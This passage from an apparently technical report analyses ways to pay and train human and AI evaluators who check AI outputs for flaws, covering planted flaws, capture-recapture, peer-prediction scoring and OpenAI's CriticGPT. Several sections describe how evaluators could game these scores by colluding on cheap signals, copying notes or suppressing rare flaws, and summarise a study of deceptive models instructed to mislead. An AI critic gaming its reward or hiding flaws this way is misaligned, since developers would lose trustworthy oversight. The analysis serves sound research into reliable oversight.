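Planted flaws also measure recall. Suppose an evaluator finds 60 of 100 planted flaws and reports 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 30 are about 60% of the real flaws, so there are about 50 real flaws and the evaluator missed about 20. With 100 planted flaws, recall could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, which puts the number of real flaws between 43 and 60.

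Before training a reward model on the verdicts, the developer has to remove the planted flaws or correct the verdicts on them.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Apart from pay, another reason to plant flaws is that people overlook rare things even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers search images for common or rare targets. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have since found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

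*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that the rarity of cancer, rather than a bad image or careless work, may cause roughly half of all misses.

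How often each type of target appears also matters. Players of Airport Scanner, a phone game, looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, if a developer plants only off-by-one errors, evaluators may become good at finding those but miss other kinds of flaw.

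Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that observers sometimes answer "absent" too quickly out of habit, and can fix such errors if they are allowed to correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared people searching at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributes the misses to drifting attention. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of another explanation, that people who rarely see a target require stronger evidence before they report one, which is called a shift in criterion.

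The effect of planting flaws depends on why evaluators miss more flaws when flaws are rare. If rarity makes their attention drift, planted flaws could raise recall without lowering precision. If rarity instead makes them require more evidence before reporting a flaw, planting lowers that threshold, so false alarms rise as well. Suppose planting raises recall from 60% to 70% and the share of clean outputs flagged from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 ordinary outputs, 50 of which have a real flaw, the evaluator would catch 35 flaws instead of 30 but raise 95 false alarms instead of about 48.

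### Planting in airports and clinics

Airports routinely plant targets using threat-image-projection systems, which insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system, and that airports also use the results to identify officers who detect too few threats. The system thus raises prevalence and measures recall, two things planted flaws would also do for AI outputs. But its wide use doesn't show that it makes officers better at finding real threats.

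Experiments on whether planting improves detection have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried for the low-prevalence effect. Adding common targets in the hope that people would then find more of the rare ones didn't work, and neither did slowing people down or having them search in pairs. Detection rose only when the experimenters inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms, as a shift in criterion would.

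*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A developer can also choose between planting flaws and adding a second search. In the running example, a second independent search costs another \$3 per output and raises recall from 60% to 84%. Planting flaws in 20% of outputs adds only 75 cents, but its effect on a person who is already searching is much less certain.

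More recent studies have had more success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that inserted trials reduced the effect, though it calls the effect stubborn. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) finds that rewards weaken it, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* finds that motivation does too. These last two results fit poorly with the view in Scientific American that people have little voluntary control over such misses.

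All of this evidence comes from looking at images. The rarity of flaws might matter less when someone reads a program line by line, because they can also run it, but the reading takes longer and they may get bored.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

A developer who hasn't planted any flaws can still estimate how many remain by comparing what two reviewers found independently. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

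Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws in a long program and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, the 10 flaws they found must be half of the total, so there are 20. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found and $m$ is the number they have in common. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so 4 remain unseen. With such small numbers, luck matters a great deal. Five flaws in common would have given an estimate of 24, and seven an estimate of 17.

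The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the program also has ten flaws that neither reviewer can recognize. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, and the estimate is still 20, but 14 flaws remain unfound instead of 4.

The same bias appears when the hard flaws are merely harder. If each flaw has its own chances $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being found by the two reviewers, the estimate comes out at roughly

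$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\overline{p_1}\;\overline{p_2}}{\overline{p_1p_2}}$$

where $N$ is the true number and the bars are averages over all flaws. If the flaws that one reviewer tends to find are also the ones the other tends to find, the denominator is larger than the numerator. For example, let there be 20 easy flaws that each reviewer finds half the time, and 20 hard ones that each finds a tenth of the time. Each reviewer then finds about 12, with about 5 in common, and the estimate is 28 instead of 40.

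Misses seem to depend partly on the target. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When the displays mixed two kinds of target, people missed the same target both times at a rate of 12.8%, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. These rates come from the same person searching twice. Two different people would probably have fewer misses in common, while two copies of the same AI critic might share nearly all of theirs.

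False alarms raise the estimate instead. If each reviewer in the first example also reports three flaws that don't exist, the counts become 15 and 13 with 6 in common, and the estimate rises from 20 to about 33. Before calculating the estimate, the developer therefore has to confirm that the reported flaws are real and decide which reports describe the same one.

Reviewers can also easily game capture-recapture if their pay depends on it. If two reviewers share notes and submit the same 12 flaws, the estimated total is exactly 12, which implies that they missed none. Comparing reviewers is cheaper than planting flaws, but it loses its value when they coordinate. Peer prediction has the same problem.

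### A collection of known errors

Planting good flaws takes expertise, especially in fields where few people can recognize an error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects such as law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution is correct or recorded what is wrong with it.

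The errors come from different sources. Those in the 222 usable medical solutions are all real mistakes by a language model, on questions chosen because models got them wrong. Experts wrote flawed solutions by hand for 191 graduate-level science questions. The flawed mathematics solutions came from language models. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts annotated each sentence separately.

With the records, researchers can check whether an evaluator found the actual flaw or rejected a solution for the wrong reason. On the science questions, the best model that Recchia and colleagues tested named the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When a model could also see the correct solution, it named the error 79% of the time, so at least some of the missed flaws were detectable. On the medical questions, the best model named 80% of the errors and a single clinician named 34%. The models date from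 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of them. Human experts matched another expert's description of the fault in 26%, which suggests that they often disagreed about what it was. This is a problem for bounties because a developer who pays only for reports that match the recorded flaw would sometimes refuse to pay for a good report.

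### When planted flaws are easier or recognizable

The main objection to planting flaws is that they may differ from real ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introduced flaws are always somewhat artificial, and that deceptive models may make other kinds of errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a visible version of the problem, in which projected threats have image artifacts or appear in unrealistic places.

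Planting flaws gives evaluators no reason to search carefully if they can spot every planted flaw at a glance. They collect those bounties, and the remaining outputs are flawed only 5% of the time, as before. At a bounty of \$21, properly searching one of those outputs earns about 63 cents on average and costs \$3.

Recall measured on planted flaws is also misleading if they are easier to find than real ones. Suppose an evaluator finds 80% of planted flaws but only 50% of 60 real ones. The developer sees 30 real flaws reported, divides by 80%, and concludes that there were about 38. The evaluator then seems to have missed about 8 real flaws, when it actually missed 30.

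Planting loses less of its benefit when evaluators recognize only some of the planted flaws. If half of the planted flaws are obvious, an evaluator can set those outputs aside, but 15.6% of the remaining outputs still have flaws. The bounty needed rises from \$21 to \$32, far below the \$100 needed without planting. A developer who suspects that some planted flaws are obvious can therefore raise the bounty somewhat instead of giving up on planting.

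The objection is more serious for golden questions because their answers must be highly certain. Choosing the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident probably selects the easiest ones. Planted flaws don't have this drawback, because the developer knows what was changed even when the change is hard to see. For example, the developer knows that the median function has a bug for even-length inputs, but three tests with odd-length inputs still miss it.

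Annotators can learn to recognize golden questions by comparing notes, and Liu and colleagues cite work showing that a small set of questions is vulnerable to this. They also cite a method that generates new questions by altering annotated data, with people checking the alterations. Regularly adding new questions makes shared notes less useful, but a program's alterations may have a recognizable style, which an AI evaluator may learn during training. The same risk applies to CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic trained on code with inserted bugs.

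Developers can also reuse real flaws that earlier evaluators caught, or natural errors like those in the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*. These have no artifacts from being planted, but someone has already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the flaws everybody misses. A developer can check how much this matters by having experts search a small sample of outputs very thoroughly, then comparing how often ordinary evaluators catch the real and the planted flaws in it. If the evaluators catch 50% of the real flaws and 80% of the planted ones, the developer can correct the recall estimates and plant harder flaws in the next batch.

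## Scoring evaluators against each other when no answer is known

Golden questions and planted flaws give a developer some known answers to score evaluators against. Many outputs have no known answer, but the developer can still show the same output to several evaluators. Peer prediction rules reward each evaluator based on how its report relates statistically to the others' reports.

### Paying for agreement

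The simplest such rule pays two evaluators when their verdicts match. In the running example, with 5% prevalence and 60% recall, two evaluators who both search disagree only when a program has a flaw and exactly one of them finds it. This happens for 0.05 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4% of programs, so they agree on 97.6%. Two evaluators who always answer "no flaw" agree on 100%, so they earn more than two who search, and they also avoid the effort of searching.

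A larger bonus doesn't help. Searching becomes worthwhile at a bonus of \$500 per match if the other evaluator also searches, but two searchers then keep \$485 per program after costs, while two silent evaluators keep \$500. Both patterns are equilibria because neither evaluator gains by changing alone, but both earn more when both stay silent.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

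Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the advantage of silence. In the simplest version of their rule, the developer takes one program that both evaluators judged, plus two different programs, one judged by each. The score is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[x_1 = x_2] - \mathbf{1}[x_1' = x_2']$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the verdicts on the shared program, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the verdicts on the two different programs, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two searchers each flag 3% of programs, so their verdicts on different programs match with probability 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2%. Counting a match as 100 points, they score 97.6 − 94.2 = 3.4 points on average. Silent evaluators agree 100% of the time on the same program and on different ones, so they score zero. Evaluators who flag at random also score zero, whatever rate they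 choose.

The average score is twice the covariance of the two verdicts. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, it equals

$$2q(1-q)(d_1-f_1)(d_2-f_2)$$

where $q$ is the prevalence of flaws, and $d$ and $f$ are the shares of flawed and clean programs that each evaluator flags. To cover a \$3 search, each point has to be worth about 88 cents. Because the formula multiplies the two evaluators' abilities, a careful evaluator's pay also depends on the partner. With a partner who finds only 10% of flaws, the same search earns about 50 cents.

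Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that searching carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any evaluator more. Their proof needs several conditions:

- Every evaluator who tries does better than guessing, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent given the truth.
- Evaluators cannot tell programs apart before examining them, and expect equally good partners on all of them.
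- Each verdict counts equally often in the subtracted term.
- Evaluators don't know who their partners are, so they can't collude.

Universal silence is still an equilibrium under these conditions, because an evaluator who searches while everyone else is silent scores zero and loses \$3. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that trusted evaluators, who always search and report honestly, can eliminate this equilibrium. Any positive chance of having a trusted partner is enough, even if the developer doesn't know which evaluators are trusted. But this assumes the developer can raise the pay as far as necessary. If trusted partners find every flaw, an evaluator who searches scores 5.7 points when paired with one. At 88 cents per point, about 60% of partners would have to be trusted to cover the \$3 cost of searching. If only 5% are, a point has to be worth about \$10.50.

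### Shared blind spots and cheap signals

Suppose both evaluators always find the same 60% of flaws and never find the other 40%. Each has the same recall as before, but they agree on every program and score 5.8 points instead of 3.4. Together they catch only 60% of flaws, while two independent evaluators would catch 84%, so the rule gives the higher score to the less useful pair. Two copies of the same AI critic may come close to this case.

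Evaluators can score even higher by ignoring flaws. If both flag the longer half of the programs, they always agree when judging the same program and agree 50% of the time when judging different ones. This gives them 50 points on average, the highest possible and about 15 times the score from honest searching, with almost no effort. A developer might become suspicious if evaluators flagged half the programs, but flagging only the longest 3% still scores 5.8 points.

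Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that a cleverer formula cannot rule this out. Their result covers any payment rule that uses only the evaluators' reports, works for any group of three or more, and requires no advance knowledge of how careful judgments are distributed. If a signal that takes little effort to observe produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful judgments, the reports look the same in both cases and must earn the same pay. Evaluators who all use that signal avoid the effort of searching, so they are all better off than if they were honest.

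The proof shows that such a situation exists for every rule, but not that every set of programs offers one. Still, evaluators can easily find signals that take little effort to obtain, and can even compute one from an item's description. Evidence on whether people coordinate on such signals is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

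### From verdicts to written critiques

Two evaluators can describe the same bug in very different words, so a developer can't rely on counting matching critiques. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying an evaluator according to how well their report predicts a peer's report. This requires knowing how likely each possible report is given any other, which isn't practical to estimate from past data when reports are free text.

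Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get these probabilities from a language model. In their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, a critique $x_i$ earns

$$\log \Pr_{\text{LLM}}(x_j \mid x_i)$$

which is the log-probability that the model assigns to the peer's critique $x_j$ after reading $x_i$. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, one of the proper rules described earlier, applied to the prediction.

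Suppose that the peer's critique of the median function says it returns the wrong value for lists of even length. If the first critique also mentions even lengths, the model might give the peer's critique a probability of 20%. If the first critique only says that the code could be clearer, the probability might be 1%. The first version then scores higher by log 20, or 3.0. (Real texts have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.)

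A critique can also help predict another critique by stating the obvious, such as that the program sorts a list. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism that also gives the model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so that repeating it doesn't raise the score. A language model also rephrases and summarizes the critiques before scoring, so similarities in style matter less.

The theoretical guarantee requires the model's predictions to be within a small error $\epsilon$ of the true probabilities. If the peer works hard and reports honestly, a careful critique then scores higher on average than a superficial one by at least

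$$I(X_i;X_j\mid X_i^l)-\epsilon$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are what the two evaluators learn through careful work, and $X_i^l$ is what the first would learn from a quick look. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the first evaluator's extra knowledge reveals about the peer's. Careful work therefore raises the first evaluator's expected pay only as far as it turns up things related to what the peer finds. If $I$ is 0.1 and careful work costs \$3 more than a quick look, each unit of score has to be worth at least \$30.

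Lu and colleagues tested both mechanisms on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with a GPT-4 review lowered the average score, and using a GPT-3.5 review lowered it further. The version with the synopsis penalized both replacements more heavily. These are average differences for models that are now old, so they are weak evidence that the score could identify a single careless review today.

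Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the idea into a metric called GEM. It subtracts the log-probability of the peer's text when the model hasn't read the critique:

$$\log \Pr_{\text{LLM}}(x_j \mid x_i)-\log \Pr_{\text{LLM}}(x_j)$$

The average of this score over many items estimates the mutual information between the two evaluators' texts. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the critique, so the incentive is unchanged, but a score of zero now means the critique gave no information about the peer's text.

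The peer's text does not have to be especially good. Xu and colleagues prove that if one evaluator's critiques are a noisier version of another's, the noisier critiques score no higher, apart from the model's prediction error. In their experiments, adding the same meaningless sentences to every review or having a language model rephrase the reviews raised the scores from a GPT-4o judge, but neither significantly raised GEM scores. However, the theory assumes that the two texts are independent given the item, so it does not cover evaluators who share blind spots.

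### Scoring and training models on each other's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the same score to the answers that language models give to a question. A separate model, called the expert, predicts each answer with and without having read another. With $n$ answers and $m$ experts, answer $A_s$ scores

$$S_s=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[\log \Pr_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr_j(A_t)\bigr]$$

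The expert only predicts text and does not determine which answer is right. A developer can reward it for accurate predictions, though Qiu and colleagues did not need to in their experiments.

They prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. A model answers honestly if it reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong. The theorem assumes that each model has only one piece of private information, its own answer, so it leaves out the signals in Gao and colleagues' argument that take little effort to get. It also doesn't cover collusion.

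This first theorem assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related. A second theorem, for a slightly different version of the score, allows these beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts. Let $I_0$ limit how much one answer can reveal about another, let $L_0$ limit how far beliefs can differ, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that a model can gain by being dishonest. With $K=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the participants and the experts each number at least

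$$16K\log\left(K+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. If $I_0+L_0$ = 1, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 5%, a multiple-choice question with four options requires about 720 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters requires about 800,000 of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for experiments with four participants and one expert.

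In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 domains, and one of them was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a 7B AI judge. The same training hardly changed ordinary Llama models, so it seems better at undoing deception than at making a normal model more accurate.

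Qiu and colleagues also report that the method resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies more on the one it has read, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

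The pattern has exceptions. In one test, the expert scored an honest and a deceptive version of the same model. SmolLM-360M gave the honest version the higher score on 80% of questions when scoring Qwen2.5-3B, but on only 54% when scoring copies of itself, as the explanation would predict. But the rate was 77% when Qwen2.5-7B scored Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size, and only 44% when Qwen2.5-3B scored the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

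The scores were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for a 0.5B expert, −0.04 for a 3B expert and −0.16 for a 7B expert, compared with 0.24 for a 7B AI judge. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each domain, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

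The method can also fail when deceptive models are not a minority. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one of four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three.

### Occasional checks by a trusted reviewer

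If a trusted reviewer can judge some of the outputs, peer prediction may be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues compare two payment rules that both check a random share of reports against a trusted reviewer's. For unchecked reports, one rule uses peer prediction and the other pays a constant amount. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the constant rule needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because honest searching is the best choice whatever the other evaluators do.

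Suppose the trusted reviewer finds every flaw and the developer scores checked reports with the Dasgupta-Ghosh formula. Searching earns 5.7 points on a checked report, and any strategy that involves no effort earns zero. If a point is worth \$10 and the developer pays a fixed amount for each unchecked report, searching becomes worthwhile once the developer checks 5.3% of reports.

Now suppose the developer uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports, at the same \$10 per point. Evaluators who all flag the longer half of the programs earn \$500 on each unchecked report. The developer would have to check about 90% of reports to make honesty more profitable for the group than this strategy. It could check fewer if it paid less for agreement, and paying nothing for agreement is the same as using the constant rule.

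Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful, though they didn't publish the calculation. The disagreement is partly about which costs to count. Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, like grades or points, and try to minimize only the number of checks. But a developer who pays money may have to limit the reward for a single verdict. If a point can't be worth more than \$1, the constant rule requires checks on 53% of reports. Spot checks also need a reviewer who can recognize the flaws, and Qiu and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that have no such reviewer.

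### AI reviewers that resemble one another

How well this scoring works for AI evaluators depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared the texts using a similarity measure on which identical texts score 1. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 for AI reviewers and 0.811 for human ones. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, at 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for humans. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in under 1%.

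Stock phrases add nothing to a reviewer's score under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, because they create as much agreement between reviews of different papers as between reviews of the same one. GEM and the score by Qiu and colleagues cancel them only if the predicting model already gives the phrase a high probability before it reads the other text. Subtracting the similarity between reviews of different papers from the similarity between reviews of the same paper leaves 0.34 for humans, 0.33 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-5.1. The comparison is rough because the same-paper figure doesn't separate the two models, but it suggests that much of the extra similarity is generic.

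The numerical ratings are a bigger problem. AI reviewers gave higher ratings than people did, which wouldn't matter under a rule based on covariance. But such a rule would reward the tendency, noted earlier, of AI reviewers' ratings to agree much more with each other than with human ones.

AI reviewers' average ratings predicted acceptance less well than human ratings did, which counts against the possibility that AI reviewers agree because they recognize quality that people miss. An accepted paper had a higher average rating than a rejected one 71% of the time with AI reviewers and 82% with human ones, though the human ratings probably also influenced the decisions. AI reviewers also seem to be influenced by writing style in similar ways. When a language model rewrote papers without improving the science, AI reviewers' ratings rose by 0.45 on average.

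### When only one evaluator finds the flaw

Suppose an evaluator has found a real flaw and is deciding whether to report it under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. If the partner flags this program with probability $\pi$ and flags 3% of programs overall, reporting the flaw instead of staying silent changes the expected score by $200(\pi-0.03)$ points. At 88 cents per point, this gives:

| Chance that the partner finds this flaw | Average gain from reporting it |
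|---|---|
| 60% | \$100 |
| 10% | \$12 |
| 3% | \$0 |
| 0% | −\$5.26 |

An evaluator who reports an ordinary flaw that the partner misses loses a little on that program, but reporting such flaws raises the evaluator's score on average. An evaluator who can find a kind of flaw that nobody else notices scores better by not reporting it. Reporting a flaw raises the expected score only if the partner's chance of flagging the same program is higher than the share of programs the partner flags overall. For a partner like the small coding model in the report's first example, which flagged 35% of programs, that chance must be above 35%.

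The logarithmic scores are more likely to penalize an honest report of a flaw when the evaluator gives only a verdict. If the predicting model treats every flaw as an ordinary one, which the peer finds 60% of the time, reporting a flaw raises the evaluator's expected score only if the peer's real chance of finding it is above 19%. A written critique can describe the flaw, and a good predicting model might use the description to predict that few others will notice it. Honest reporting then never lowers the expected score, but the evaluator scores only about 0.03 for a flaw that nobody else can find, compared with 1.44 for an ordinary one.

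Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can be rewarded for helping to predict other people's mistakes. This is of little use to an evaluator who finds a rare flaw, because the others mistakenly approve the program, and the predicting model already assigns a 97% probability to their approval.

With spot checks, an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on the other evaluators' opinions. Suppose the developer checks 5.3% of reports and pays \$10 per point. Reporting a real flaw that the trusted reviewer also finds then raises expected pay by \$100, even if no other evaluator would have found it. If the reviewer misses the flaw, reporting it costs the evaluator about \$5. A trusted reviewer that is another copy of the same AI model would therefore discourage reports of the flaws that this model overlooks.

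## Rewarding AI critics for the flaws they report

Developers can also turn bounties and fines into training rewards for an AI critic. A person under a badly designed pay rule may still work carefully out of habit or pride, but over thousands of critiques, training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks that have nothing to do with finding flaws.

### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

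*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's code. Contractors first put bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They could run an existing critic on the changed code, and were asked to insert only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce it.

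The same contractors then compared four critiques of the changed code, three from AI models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique included the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a complaint too minor to be useful). They also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that this reward model scored highly. The reward therefore depended on how the contractors weighed a caught bug against a false alarm, not on a direct count of bugs.

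Inserting bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 judged that comparison.

The inserted bugs also shaped what the critic looked for. Before OpenAI added a search procedure, CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Planted flaws could likewise teach human evaluators to overlook types of flaw that are rarely planted.

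### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT's critiques with those written by ChatGPT and by contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about fifty minutes per critique. Raters didn't know who or what had written each critique. The natural bugs below are ones an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's code.

| Bugs | Comparison | First one preferred |
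|---|---|---|
| Inserted | CriticGPT against contractors | over 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% |
| Natural | Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Both AI models also caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. Some of these bugs were well hidden. OpenAI trained another model to tell changed code from unchanged code, and critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs in the 10% of cases where that model was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

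The AI critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than the contractors' did. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives this as part of the reason raters preferred CriticGPT. CriticGPT's rate was still quite high, and it sometimes exaggerated the seriousness of real problems.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT edited its critiques, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, and their rate of nitpicks and invented bugs fell between the rates for CriticGPT and for contractors working alone. So the contractors mostly improved the precision of CriticGPT's critiques.

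OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This comparison overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed an invented one.

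The critiques did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems, where the contractors had 20 minutes to tell a correct program from a wrong one without running either. OpenAI had sampled many attempts to get these programs but only one critique for each, and it suspects that this difference in computation is why the critiques didn't help more.

### How a penalty sets the number of claims

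McAleese and colleagues found that critics which invent more bugs also tend to catch more real ones. A small example shows why. Suppose that a critic has five suspicions about a program, and that they are real flaws with probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 5%. On average, 1.95 of the five are real. If the reward is one point for each real flaw and minus $F$ points for each false alarm, reporting a suspicion with probability $p$ raises the expected reward when

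$$p > \frac{F}{1+F}$$

The best policy then depends on $F$:

| Penalty $F$ | Claims reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 5 | 39% | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.11 | 4 | 48% | 97% |
| 0.11 to 0.43 | 3 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.43 to 1.5 | 2 | 75% | 77% |
| 1.5 to 9 | 1 | 90% | 46% |
| Above 9 | 0 | – | 0% |

With no penalty, the critic should report everything, and with a penalty above 9 it should report nothing. The critic has the same information about the program in every row. So if two critics have equal ability but different thresholds, the one that invents more bugs will also catch more. To improve precision and recall together, a critic needs suspicions closer to 0% or 100%.

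The penalty also gives the critic a reason to check its suspicions. Suppose it can settle the 60% suspicion by running the program. Without a penalty, checking gains it nothing, because it earns 0.6 points on average either way. At $F$ = 1, an unchecked report earns only 0.2 points on average, so checking adds 0.4. From $F$ = 1.5 upwards, the critic would drop the suspicion if it couldn't check, so checking adds the full 0.6. A high penalty therefore reduces recall most when the critic can't test its suspicions.

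Rewarding precision alone has the same effect as a very high penalty. OpenHands, which makes AI coding agents, describes in *The Verification Stack* (2026) how it measures its own review bot. It defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that programmers adopt, and it counts a review without suggestions as perfectly precise. This is reasonable for a measurement the company reads alongside recall, since making no suggestions is correct when the code is good. As a training reward, this precision score would give the top score to a critic that never made a suggestion.

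### CriticGPT's length control

OpenAI could adjust CriticGPT's threshold after training. Its search procedure forces the critic to quote a piece of the code, so that it has to comment on that piece. The procedure samples four such critiques, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues each of them in four ways. Three rounds of this bring the total to 28 critiques, from which it chooses the one with the highest value of

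$$\text{reward model score} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $m$ is the length modifier. A positive $m$ works like a bonus for each claim, true or false. In the example, suppose that the reward model's score goes up by 1 for a real flaw and down by 1 for a false alarm. At $m$ = 0, only claims that are more likely true than false are worth adding, so the chosen critique contains two. At $m$ = 0.5 the threshold falls to 25% and the critique contains three claims, which raises recall from 77% to 92% and lowers precision from 75% to 60%. At $m$ = 1 every claim is worth adding.

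The real reward model scores whole critiques, so the effect of one more claim is less regular than this. OpenAI tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two to five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four as its standard. Without the search, CriticGPT's claims were much more precise than ordinary ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less comprehensive, partly because ChatGPT had received more training.

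McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training a generator. Testing this was too expensive because each setting would have needed new human ratings and a separately trained generator.

### Rewarding critiques that match a person's

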